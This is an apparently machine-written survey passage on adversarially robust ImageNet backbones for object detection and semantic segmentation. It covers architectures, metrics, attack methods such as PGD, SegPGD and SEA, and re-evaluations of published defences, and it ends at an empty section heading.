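# Adversarially robust backbones for object detection and semantic segmentation

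## How detectors and segmentation networks use a pretrained backbone

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label ("dog", "bus") and a confidence score. A semantic segmentation network returns a class for every pixel. Both tasks are called dense prediction because the network produces many outputs spread over the image instead of one. Both kinds of network usually start from one already trained to classify the main object in a photograph, nearly always on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Builders keep that network's feature-extracting layers, called the backbone, and replace its final classifying layer with new layers for the task. These new layers are called the head in a detector and the decoder in a segmentation network.

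All of these networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which change each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Such a perturbation can make a classifier output the wrong label, and Li, Chen and Hu (2023) note in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* that it can also reduce a detector's accuracy to nearly zero. The best-established defence for classifiers is adversarial training, which means training on images perturbed in this way. It takes a lot of computation, but several groups have already done it on ImageNet and put the resulting networks online, so a builder can download one and use it as a backbone. Whether the finished detector also resists attack depends on which parts of the network lie between the pixels and the output, and on how the builder trained them.

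### One image through Faster R-CNN

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector that first proposes regions that might hold an object, then classifies each region. Current versions usually include a feature pyramid, which *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection* (Lin, Dollár and colleagues, 2016) added. For example, the backbone could be ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, with an input image 800 pixels high and 1,024 wide.

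The backbone processes the image in stages, and each of the last four stages outputs a feature map, which is a grid with a long list of numbers at every position. The maps are called C2, C3, C4 and C5. Their strides, the distances in image pixels between neighbouring positions, are 4, 8, 16 and 32. For an 800 × 1024 image, C2 is therefore a grid of 200 × 256 positions and C5 a grid of 25 × 32. C2 is precise about location but holds mostly low-level information, while C5 is coarse but holds most of the information that separates a dog from a bus. An ImageNet classifier typically bases its label on C5 alone.

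The feature pyramid combines all four. It starts at the coarse end, where a 1 × 1 convolution (a linear map that acts on each position separately) turns C5 into the first pyramid level. To get the next level, the network doubles the resolution of the first by copying values, then adds C4 after a separate 1 × 1 convolution. It repeats this step with C3 and then C2. A 3 × 3 convolution then smooths each level, giving P5, P4, P3 and P2, and subsampling P5 adds a coarser P6. This design gives even the finest level class information from the coarse end, as well as a short, direct connection to C2.

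Next, a small region proposal network slides over every level. At each position it considers three reference boxes, or anchors, one wide, one square and one tall, with areas that grow from 32² pixels on P2 to 512² on P6. For each anchor it outputs an objectness score, which estimates whether any object is there, and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor toward that object. If $x_a$ and $w_a$ are the anchor's horizontal centre and width, and $x$ and $w$ those of the predicted box, the horizontal pair is

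$$t_x = \frac{x - x_a}{w_a}, \qquad t_w = \log\frac{w}{w_a},$$

and the vertical pair has the same form. The five grids for this image have 68,208 positions between them, which makes about 205,000 anchors, every one with its own score.

Most of the resulting boxes are background or near-copies of each other. Non-maximum suppression removes the near-copies by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting every box that overlaps it too much, and repeating with the next highest that remains. Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Ren and colleagues delete a proposal when its IoU with a higher-scoring one exceeds 0.7. Lin and colleagues pass 1,000 regions per image to the second stage at test time.

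That stage needs features for each region, so it has to pick a pyramid level. A region of width $w$ and height $h$ goes to level $P_k$ with

$$k = \left\lfloor 4 + \log_2\!\left(\sqrt{wh}/224\right)\right\rfloor,$$

where 224 pixels is the usual size of an ImageNet training image. A 224-pixel square uses P4, and a 112-pixel square uses the finer P3. The detector pools the features inside the region into a 7 × 7 grid and runs them through two fully connected layers. One output layer then gives class scores, including a score for "background", and another refines the box. A last round of non-maximum suppression leaves the final list.

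Only the backbone starts with pretrained weights. The pyramid, the proposal network, and the class and box layers start with random weights, so their behavior under attack comes from training on the detection data.

### FCOS, DETR and UPerNet

Tian, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *FCOS*, dropped both the anchors and the proposal stage. Every position on five pyramid levels, with strides from 8 to 128, directly outputs a score for each class, the distances $l, t, r, b$ from that position to the left, top, right and bottom sides of the box, and a "center-ness" score. The target for that last score is

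$$\sqrt{\frac{\min(l,r)}{\max(l,r)} \times \frac{\min(t,b)}{\max(t,b)}},$$

which is 1 at the middle of the object and falls to 0 at its edge. Multiplying it into the class score pushes down boxes that come from off-centre positions, which tend to be poor, and non-maximum suppression does the rest. An 800 × 1,024 image gives 17,064 positions, far fewer than the anchors above, though each position now has 80 class scores on a dataset with 80 classes. The design is still a test bed for robustness work: *LipSSD* (2026) uses it to check whether a method that limits how fast a network's output can change with its input carries over from an older detector.

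*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduces DETR, which feeds a single backbone map at stride 32, here 800 positions, to a transformer. The transformer's layers let every position exchange information with every other. Its second half also takes a fixed set of learned vectors, called object queries, and turns each into either one box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm matches each true object to exactly one query, which discourages duplicates, so the detector needs no suppression step. In DN-DETR, a variant that Li and colleagues chose because it trains faster, the backbone has about 23 million parameters and the new layers have about 20 million.

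Segmentation networks reuse the backbone in much the same way. *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduces UPerNet, which first pools the last backbone map at several grid sizes to give each position some summary of the whole scene, then builds a feature pyramid. The decoder resizes all pyramid levels to the finest resolution, stacks them, merges them with a convolution and classifies every position. It then enlarges the result to give one class per image pixel, without needing boxes or non-maximum suppression.

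### Scoring the output

A detection is correct if its class matches that of a true box and its IoU with that box reaches a threshold, provided the box hasn't already been matched to a higher-confidence detection. All detections of a class are ranked by confidence. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, averaged over classes. AP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, which is fairly forgiving, since a box of exactly the right size can be off by a third of its width and still pass. COCO AP averages the result over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it rewards tight boxes. Li and colleagues focus on AP50 because they consider it more practical.

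For segmentation, pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right class. The other measure, mIoU, applies the overlap idea to regions. For each class $s$, count the true positive, false positive and false negative pixels over the whole test set, and compute

$$\text{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{TP_s + FP_s + FN_s}, \qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K} \text{IoU}_s,$$

with $K$ the number of classes. The two can differ a lot. If 90% of the pixels are road and 10% are pedestrians, a network that labels everything "road" has 90% pixel accuracy and an mIoU of 45%.

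Most of the evidence comes from three datasets, all much smaller than ImageNet. PASCAL VOC has 20 object classes and, in the usual detection split, 16,551 training images. COCO has 80 classes and 118,287 training images. ADE20K, used for segmentation, has 150 classes and 20,210 training images.

### Perturbations and adversarial training

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and an attack raises the same number. For a detector with parameters $\theta$ and an image with $K$ labelled boxes (here $K$ counts objects), Li and colleagues write the loss as a classification part plus a box regression part:

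$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_{\text{cls}}(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_{\text{reg}}(\hat{b}_i, b_i).$$

Here $y_i$ and $b_i$ are the true class and box, and the hats mark the predictions. This form omits that, in a working detector, the classification part also covers positions with no object, while the regression part covers only positions that have one. An attacker can therefore succeed by making objects vanish, making the network report objects in empty background, or moving boxes.

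For segmentation the loss is a sum over pixels $a$, usually of the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seg}} = \sum_{a} \ell\big(f_\theta(x)_a,\, y_a\big).$$

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that makes the loss as large as possible while staying within a limit:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

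The ℓ∞ norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, so the perturbation budget ε caps each value separately. With ε = 8/255, each colour channel of each pixel can change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. A change this small is barely visible, but the attacker can set about 2.5 million values in the example image. Some robust backbones are trained under the ℓ2 norm, which measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, so their budgets are not comparable with ℓ∞ budgets.

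In a white-box attack the attacker has the full model, weights included, and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, back through head and backbone together. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses that gradient in small steps:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \text{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L})\big).$$

Each step moves each value of the perturbation by α in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any value beyond ±ε back to that limit. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value that starts at zero and always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps. Attacks for dense prediction use the same loop but vary the loss in this formula.

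Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximization finds a damaging perturbation for each training image, usually with a few PGD steps, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Detectors and segmentation networks can be trained the same way, using their own losses. According to *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023), training with $k$ attack steps takes $k+1$ times as long as ordinary training, so five steps make it six times as slow. The resulting robustness is only empirical, meaning that the attacks tried at a given perturbation budget mostly failed. Li and colleagues report that methods that prove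 robustness for detectors work only for very small perturbations.

### What a robust backbone offers, and four ways to use it

A robust backbone is an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier with its last layer removed. A clean backbone is made the same way, but its classifier is trained without adversarial perturbations.

*Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Yamada and Otani, 2022) examines whether a classifier's robustness carries over to detection and segmentation, though mainly for image corruptions such as blur and noise. Adversarial robustness may not carry over, because the classifier's adversarial training involved only one label per image, computed from the last feature map. If a perturbation badly disturbs C2 but the later stages cancel the disturbance, the label stays correct and the training loss does not penalize the disturbance. A feature pyramid still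 passes C2 to the new layers. Those layers then make thousands of predictions per image, or more than 100,000 in segmentation, none of which were part of the ImageNet training. However, an attacker who wants to ruin the whole output has to change most of these predictions with one perturbation, which Croce and colleagues describe as a much harder optimization problem than fooling a classifier.

What happens also depends on the training after the builder loads the backbone. Experiments compare four routes.

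| Route | Starting backbone | Weights that change on the new task | Images in that training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Robust | All | Unperturbed |
| Frozen backbone, clean-trained head or decoder | Robust | Only those outside the backbone | Unperturbed |
| Adversarial fine-tuning from a clean backbone | Clean | All | Perturbed |
| Adversarial fine-tuning from a robust backbone | Robust | All | Perturbed |

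Clean fine-tuning is the easiest to adopt, since an existing training script needs only a different weights file. However, Yamada and Otani warn that updates on clean images may erase the robust features. Freezing the backbone prevents this but probably lowers clean accuracy, because the features can no longer adapt to the task. Even with frozen weights, a perturbed image still produces perturbed feature maps, which the new layers have not been trained on.

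Adversarial fine-tuning deals with that directly. Earlier work on robust detectors usually started it from a clean backbone, so the network had to acquire all of its robustness from a detection dataset far smaller than ImageNet. Li and colleagues argue that adversarial training needs more data than such a dataset provides. A network that starts from a robust backbone has less robustness to acquire, provided that fine-tuning does not undo what the backbone already has.

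The routes overlap. Li and colleagues treat freezing as a backbone learning rate of zero, and also try a tenth of the normal rate and the full rate. They also combine a frozen robust backbone with adversarial training of the remaining layers, which the table doesn't include. The two adversarial routes give the cleanest comparison, because they can be run with the same attack steps and training time so that only the starting weights differ. This comparison leaves out the compute needed for adversarial ImageNet training, which a builder can avoid by downloading the weights but which is considerable if nobody has published the backbone they need.

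## Measuring robustness to attack in detection and segmentation

A robustness figure is a detector's AP50 or a segmentation network's mIoU on attacked test images. It is an upper bound on the model's robustness, since a stronger attack under the same perturbation budget may lower it. Tests of image classifiers mostly rely on AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard built around it. Detection and segmentation have no equally established standard, and several defences that looked strong in their own papers kept almost no accuracy when other groups used stronger attacks.

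### Three attacks on a detector

A detector's loss has a classification part and a box regression part, so an attacker has to choose which to raise. Li and colleagues run PGD with three different objectives:

- $A_{\text{cls}}$ raises only the classification loss.
- $A_{\text{reg}}$ raises only the regression loss, which pushes boxes off their objects.
- $A_{\text{cwa}}$ raises both, with a weight $w_i$ on each object that depends on how many objects of its class are in the image:

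$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cwa}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\ell_{\text{cls}}(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\ell_{\text{reg}}(\hat{b}_i, b_i).$$

Without the weights, an image with thirty people and one dog would give a gradient that is nearly all about people.

Each attack takes 20 steps of size ε/4. Li and colleagues also tried ε/10, ε/2 and ε, and ε/4 was the most effective. They left out AutoAttack because it is slow on detectors and some of its components apply only to classification.

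Earlier papers on robust detectors had used either a single step or PGD with a step equal to the full budget ε. A step this large severely weakens the attack. If the perturbation starts at zero and moves by ε each time, each pixel value can change only by −ε, 0 or +ε, and the attack keeps jumping between these values. With steps of ε/4, each pixel value has nine possible changes, and the attack can settle on a good combination.

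Li and colleagues then re-tested three published defences on PASCAL VOC at ε = 8/255, all of which start from a clean backbone. MTD creates its training perturbations by increasing whichever of the two losses is larger for each object. CWAT uses the class-weighted loss above. AARD, also known as RobustDet, adds a discriminator to distinguish perturbed images from clean ones and trains different parts of the network on each. The tests used SSD, an early one-stage detector, and measured AP50 on the 4,952 test images.

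| Training method | Clean images | $A_{\text{cls}}$ | $A_{\text{reg}}$ | $A_{\text{cwa}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

MTD and CWAT do defend against attacks, but no better than plain adversarial training on the unmodified detection loss. The same holds on Faster R-CNN, where the three methods score between 18.2 and 19.1 under the classification attack.

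The AARD paper claimed 41.5 AP50 under the classification attack. Li and colleagues re-tested the method with the released code and weights at the same budget, changing only the step size, and measured 0.7, which is below the undefended detector. They found that the discriminator detects only large perturbations, so it misses a series of small updates.

In hindsight, AARD's clean score was a reason to doubt its robustness. AARD lost less than one point of clean AP50, while every detector in the table with some robustness lost more than 20. The small loss was not proof, since a better starting backbone can also reduce the drop in clean AP50.

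The scores in the table also depend heavily on the choice of attack. Adversarially trained detectors keep about 38 AP50 under the regression attack and about 20 under the other two, probably because AP50 tolerates fairly large box errors. Since a real attacker would choose the most damaging attack, the lowest score is the one to quote. Even that score overstates robustness, because an attacker could choose a different objective for each image.

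### Why cross-entropy makes a weak attack on segmentation

Cross-entropy, the usual segmentation loss, is a poor guide for an attacker who has to flip many pixels at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability the network gives to class $k$ at some pixel, $u_k$ the raw score behind that probability, and $y$ the true class. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{CE}}}{\partial u_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y].$$

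With two classes, the gradient of a pixel's cross-entropy loss with respect to its logits has length $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. A correctly classified pixel with $p_y = 0.9$ has a gradient of length 0.14, while a misclassified pixel with $p_y = 0.01$ has one of length 1.40. Each PGD step follows the sum over all pixels, so the misclassified pixel gets about ten times the weight of the one the attacker still needs to flip. For any number of classes, Croce and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the gradient's length that both grow as $p_y$ falls to zero.

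The attacks designed for segmentation all reduce the influence of pixels that are already wrong. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split the loss into correctly classified pixels $P^T$ and wrongly classified pixels $P^F$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1-\lambda(t)}{HW}\sum_{j \in P^T} \ell_j + \frac{\lambda(t)}{HW}\sum_{k \in P^F} \ell_k, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T},$$

where $HW$ is the number of pixels, $t$ the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. At the first step λ is zero, so only correct pixels count. By the last step it is almost ½, and both groups count about equally. The obvious alternative is to keep λ at zero throughout, but then pixels that the attack has already flipped can drift back to the right class while nothing in the loss holds them in place.

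CosPGD weights pixels continuously instead. It passes the raw scores through a sigmoid σ and multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the result and the true label:

$$\frac{\sigma(u_y)}{\|\sigma(u)\|_2}\cdot \ell_{\text{CE}}.$$

The factor is near 1 when only the true class has a high score and near 0 when the network is confidently wrong, so no schedule is needed.

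Croce and colleagues built their Segmentation Ensemble Attack, SEA, from three other losses. Masked cross-entropy drops every pixel that is currently wrong. A class-balanced version also divides each remaining pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class. The third loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted distribution $p$ and the distribution $e_y$ that puts all its weight on the true class:

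$$D_{\text{JS}}(p \,\|\, e_y) = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(e_y \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p + e_y),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Unlike cross-entropy this loss has a ceiling, and its gradient goes to zero as $p_y$ does.

The gradient formulas give the following lengths for three pixels in a two-class problem. PGD uses only the sign of the summed gradient, so only the ratio within each row matters.

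| Loss | Still correct ($p_y$ = 0.9) | Just flipped ($p_y$ = 0.4) | Long lost ($p_y$ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0.85 | 1.40 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, last of 100 steps | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The Jensen-Shannon loss gives substantial weight to pixels that have just become misclassified and little to those misclassified with high confidence. Masking gives weight only to pixels that are still classified correctly, so misclassified pixels may flip back and forth. Croce and colleagues conjecture that this is why the Jensen-Shannon loss tends to work better at small perturbation budgets, where most pixels are near the decision boundary, and masking at large ones, where misclassified pixels rarely become correct again.

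### Attacking mIoU

These losses mostly aim at pixel accuracy, while papers usually report mIoU. An attacker can't optimize mIoU one image at a time, because it depends on pixel counts pooled over the whole test set. Croce and colleagues get around this with a bound. Take the IoU of a class $s$ and leave the false positives out of its denominator. What remains there is $N_s$, the number of pixels that truly belong to the class, and the fraction can only have grown, so $\text{IoU}_s \le TP_s/N_s$. The right-hand side is the accuracy on class $s$. Averaging over the $K$ classes, with $TP_{s,i}$ for the true positives in image $i$, gives

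$$\text{mIoU} \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i,\,s}\frac{TP_{s,i}}{N_s}.$$

Class-balanced accuracy is therefore an upper bound on mIoU. It is a sum over images in which each correct pixel of class $s$ counts $1/N_s$, so an attacker can lower it one image at a time. The balanced loss divides by $N_s$ to match this weighting, using $N_s$ from the training set so that the attack needs no test-set statistics.

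Suppose a test set has 900 pixels of class A and 100 of class B, and an attack flips 90 of the B pixels to A. Pixel accuracy is still 91%. The IoU is 900/990, or 0.91, for A and 10/100, or 0.10, for B. The mIoU is therefore about 0.50, close to the bound of (1.00 + 0.10)/2 = 0.55.

If the attack instead flips 90 pixels of A to B, accuracy is again 91%, but the IoUs are 0.90 and 0.53 and mIoU is 0.71. Flipping the same number of pixels does far more damage in the rare class, and the weights reflect this by counting a B pixel nine times as much as an A pixel. However, the bound in this second case is 0.95, far above the mIoU of 0.71, because it omits the false positives that lowered the IoU of B. An attack on the bound therefore does not directly exploit such false positives.

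### How SEA combines its attacks

SEA runs 300 iterations with each of its three losses, using APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Croce and colleagues noticed that the attack sometimes got stuck at the target budget even though a larger budget reduced accuracy to zero, which meant the gradients were still useful. So they start above the target budget and reduce it in stages. For a target of 8/255, the attack spends 90 iterations at 16/255, 90 at 12/255 and the last 120 at 8/255, clipping the perturbation each time the budget drops. With the same total number of iterations, this beat both 300 iterations at a constant budget and three restarts of 100 in almost every case. Going from 300 to 500 iterations changed the result by only about 0.1 points.

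The last step is to choose the worst of the three perturbations for each image. This is trivial for pixel accuracy but a combinatorial problem for mIoU, because switching the perturbation on one image changes totals that all images share. SEA uses a greedy search that starts from the single attack with the lowest mIoU, goes through the images in random order, and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU. It stops when a full round doesn't lower the mIoU any further, usually after 5 to 10 rounds. This finds a local optimum, so the true worst-case mIoU over the three attacks could be lower.

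SEA is much stronger than earlier attacks at high perturbation budgets. On one UPerNet that Croce and colleagues trained adversarially on PASCAL VOC, mIoU at 12/255 is 26.4 under CosPGD, 15.8 under SegPGD and 5.5 under SEA. SEA uses three times as much computation as the other two, but its balanced masked loss alone, run for the same 300 iterations as they are, lowers mIoU to 6.7. At 4/255 the three attacks differ little, with mIoUs of 65.6, 64.8 and 64.9 respectively.

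### The collapse of DDC-AT

Xu, Zhao and Jia (2021) introduced DDC-AT in the first in-depth study of adversarial training for segmentation. The method adds branches to the network during training and uses batches of half clean and half perturbed images. Its weights are public, so several groups have attacked them. All the figures below are for the segmentation network PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, at a budget of about 8/255. Evaluation details differ slightly between groups.

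| Dataset | Attack on DDC-AT | Iterations | mIoU | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | None | – | 75.9 | Gu and colleagues |
| | PGD | 10 | 28.5 | |
| | PGD | 20 | 19.0 | |
| | PGD | 100 | 10.5 | |
| | CosPGD | 300 | 3.2 | Croce and colleagues |
| | SegPGD | 300 | 1.3 | |
| | SEA | 3 × 300 | 0.0 | |

SEA reduces mIoU to 0 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and to 0.1 at 2/255, even though ten iterations of PGD would support a claim of decent robustness.

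Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, reached the same verdict on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, by a different route. Their attack CIRA ignores the output and disturbs the features where the backbone hands over to the decoder. If $f^b$ is the backbone and $z$ a random vector, it looks for the perturbation δ that maximizes

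$$\text{CosSim}\big(f^b(x+\delta),\, z\big),$$

which drags the features toward a meaningless direction. It is cheap because it never runs the decoder. A hybrid, CIRA+, gives equal weight to this term and to the ordinary cross-entropy at the output. DDC-AT has an mIoU of 71.7 on clean Cityscapes images. It keeps 28.7 after 6 iterations of PGD and 14.3 after 120, but only 0.5 after 120 iterations of CIRA+.

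For comparison, they trained the same PSPNet with plain PGD, using only perturbed images. After 6 iterations of PGD, this network scores 19.0 mIoU and DDC-AT scores 28.7. When they use the most damaging of their attacks on each test image, it scores 10.1 and DDC-AT scores 0.5. So a weak test can rank a broken defence above one that partly works, as well as inflate every score.

Halmosi and Jelasity speculate that half-clean batches cause gradient obfuscation, where damaging perturbations still exist but the network's gradients no longer point toward them. Some support comes from attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that makes 99% of pixels wrong. ALMAProx, an accurate but computationally intensive attack of this kind, fails to reach 99% at any perturbation size on many images for the half-clean networks, but it succeeds for all the networks trained only on perturbed images. DAG,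 a cruder attack, does better than ALMAProx on the half-clean networks.

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, extended this to 22 robust models and ten attacks, including an earlier four-loss version of SEA. They kept the most damaging result for each image. Every network trained on batches in which half the images were clean scored nearly zero, on two datasets and with two architectures. These included networks they trained themselves with the SegPGD code, because the original weights aren't public. Gu and colleagues had reported 14.5 mIoU for a SegPGD-trained PSPNet on PASCAL VOC after 100 iterations of PGD, but the retrained version scored 0.02.

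No single attack was strongest in every case. An attack that lowers the cosine similarity between the output scores and the true labels was usually the strongest against ordinary networks, while the SEA losses did better against the more robust ones. Some attacks barely worked on some networks. For example, DAG with its smaller step size lowered the mIoU of a DDC-AT network on Cityscapes only from 49.6 on clean images to 45.3 (both averaged per image), while the ten attacks together lowered it to 0.02.

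### What an average can hide

The usual mIoU pools pixels over the whole test set, so large objects dominate it. Suppose two images each contain a bird, one covering 9,900 pixels and the other 100. If an attack erases only the small bird, the pooled IoU for "bird" is 0.99, while averaging the IoU of each image gives 0.50. Halmosi and colleagues report both versions, and the gap can be wide. For one of the networks that Croce and colleagues trained from a robust backbone, mIoU under attack on PASCAL VOC is 32.8 when pooled and 13.2 when averaged over images, although the two agree to within two points on clean images. In the predicted masks, small objects disappear while large ones remain.

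Background pixels can inflate measured robustness in the same way. They make up 74% of the PASCAL VOC validation set. A PSPNet trained only on PGD-perturbed images keeps 39% pixel accuracy under attack but only 8% on foreground pixels, so most of the pixels it still classifies correctly are background.

Leaving the background out of training lets an attacker make the network predict objects there. Croce and colleagues therefore train with background as an extra class. On ADE20K, an ordinary network scores 43.8 mIoU on the other 150 classes with or without this extra class.

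### The 2025 benchmark

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) evaluates 76 segmentation models on four datasets and 61 detectors on two, far more networks than any of the studies above. Its 6,139 evaluations also include image corruptions such as blur and fog. It attacks segmentation models with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, and detectors with general-purpose gradient attacks such as PGD. The main result for each model is its lowest score across the iterative attacks after 20 iterations, usually with perturbations limited to 8/255.

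Nearly all of these models were trained in the ordinary way, and at that budget almost every segmentation model fails completely, so there is little to rank. SegPGD and CosPGD can't run on Mask2Former, a transformer-based model, because its implementation gives no loss for individual pixels. Under PGD, it looked slightly more robust than the rest. But with 40 iterations at only 2/255, it fell to 0.35 mIoU, compared with 3.8 for a small SegFormer, another transformer-based network. The benchmark's conclusion is that Mask2Former is harder to attack, not more robust.

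The benchmark is of little use for adversarially trained models. They appear only in one appendix table on segmentation, with results copied from earlier papers, and the supplement has no matching section for detectors. The table lists DDC-AT at 23.0 mIoU after 10 iterations of CosPGD, though SEA reduces the same method to zero. Another row gives an attacked mIoU of 79.5 for a network whose clean mIoU is 75.2, so the two values are probably swapped.

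### What remains untested

The main gap is the lack of strong black-box attacks, which query the network and use only its outputs. AutoAttack includes one for classifiers because it can expose a defence that merely hides its gradients. SEA has none, and Croce and colleagues leave designing one to future work, noting that gradient masking is typically not an issue after adversarial training. That is only partly reassuring, because Halmosi and Jelasity suspect obfuscated gradients in the half-clean networks, which also had adversarial training.

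Transfer attacks, which compute a perturbation on one network and apply it to another, are a poor substitute for attacks with full access to the target network. Croce and colleagues tried them on a robust Segmenter, a transformer-based network, with an mIoU of 28.7 on clean ADE20K images. At 8/255, perturbations from an ordinary Segmenter lowered the mIoU to 28.0, and those from an adversarially trained one lowered it to 23.8. SEA, with full access, lowered it to 5.4.

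Internal-feature attacks are another gap, and they are especially relevant to robust backbones. CIRA+ targets backbone features where they enter the decoder, but Halmosi and Jelasity ran it only on networks that did not start from a robust backbone, and the 2024 study did not include it among its ten attacks.

There is less evidence for detectors. The protocol of Li and colleagues is much stricter than earlier ones, but it runs attacks for only 20 steps, which was often too few in segmentation. It also reports its three attacks separately instead of taking the worst result for each image. Attacking a detector may take fewer steps because it makes fewer predictions per image than a segmentation network, but I would treat that as a guess until someone publishes results from longer attacks.

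### Checklist for a claimed robustness figure

- **Budget.** Check ε and the norm. Most figures here use 8/255, and Halmosi and Jelasity put the point where perturbations become visible at about half that. A result at 2/255 or under ℓ2 is not comparable.
- **Steps.** The step size should be well below ε. For segmentation, look for at least 100 iterations, and preferably evidence that the score has stopped falling.
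- **Objectives.** One loss is not enough. Take the lowest score across several, chosen per image if available.
- **Gradient path.** The attack should run through everything the defence adds, such as a discriminator, as well as backbone and head.
- **Clean score and batches.** Be suspicious if robustness seems to cost nothing on clean images, or if half of each training batch was clean.
- **Metric.** Pixel accuracy can stay high while rare classes vanish, and pooled mIoU can stay high while small objects do. Check whether background counts.
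- **Independent test.** Prefer models with public weights that another group has attacked. If a black-box attack does more damage than the white-box one, the white-box figure is unreliable.

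## Training on clean images on top of a robust backbone

Training a detector on clean images on top of a robust backbone gives almost no protection against attack. It may slightly improve accuracy on clean images, which is what the first detection experiments with robust backbones measured. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested whether robust classifiers are better starting points for other tasks, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet. Adversarial training pushes a network to ignore changes that people also ignore, so its features may be more useful for other tasks. When all the weights were fine-tuned, the best robust network beat the best normally trained one on 10 of 12 image classification datasets.

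For detection, they trained Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and Detectron2's default settings, changing only the initial weights. On PASCAL VOC, they compared one clean backbone with twelve robust ones, each adversarially trained with a different ℓ2 budget. AP, averaged over IoU thresholds, was 52.80 with the clean backbone and 53.87 with the best robust one. On COCO, they had enough compute to test only three robust backbones. AP there rose from 39.80 to 40.07, where each figure is a mean over four runs with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

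The comparison favours the robust backbones, because the best of twelve somewhat noisy results will usually beat a single result even if all the backbones are equally good. The three COCO backbones also had the highest AP in shorter trial runs. The clean ResNet-50 that Detectron2 normally uses, which isn't in this comparison, scores 0.07 AP higher on COCO than the best robust backbone. So these results are decent evidence that a well-chosen robust backbone doesn't reduce clean accuracy, but weaker evidence that it improves it.

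Salman and colleagues did not attack the detectors and, as Li and colleagues point out, neither reported nor claimed adversarial robustness for dense prediction.

### The plain swap under attack

*FROD* (Awais, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) trained RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with anchors and a feature pyramid, on clean PASCAL VOC images with either a clean or a robust ResNet-50 backbone. It used the default settings of a standard training script, which retrains three of the backbone's four blocks and freezes its batch normalization layers. The attack was ten steps of PGD (PGD-10) on the classification loss at ε = 8/255.

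Replacing the clean backbone with the robust one lowered AP50 on clean images from 64.8 to 59.6 and raised AP50 under attack only from 0.01 to 0.59, so an attacker can still disable the detector almost completely.

Awais and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting of robustness. It could happen because the clean training loss never includes attacked images, so nothing in ordinary training keeps a backbone robust. For example, a detector might use a faint texture whose value is +0.01 when a dog is present and −0.01 when there is none. With a weight of 200, the texture adds 2 to the dog score on every clean image of a dog, so training on clean images will favour a large weight. An attacker limited to changes of 8/255, about 0.03, can push the value from +0.01 to −0.02, and the texture then subtracts 4 from the score.

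*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the same pattern more broadly. The study fine-tuned 231 models with seven methods and found that models gain accuracy on a new task partly by learning non-robust features.

### Why the two studies disagree on clean accuracy

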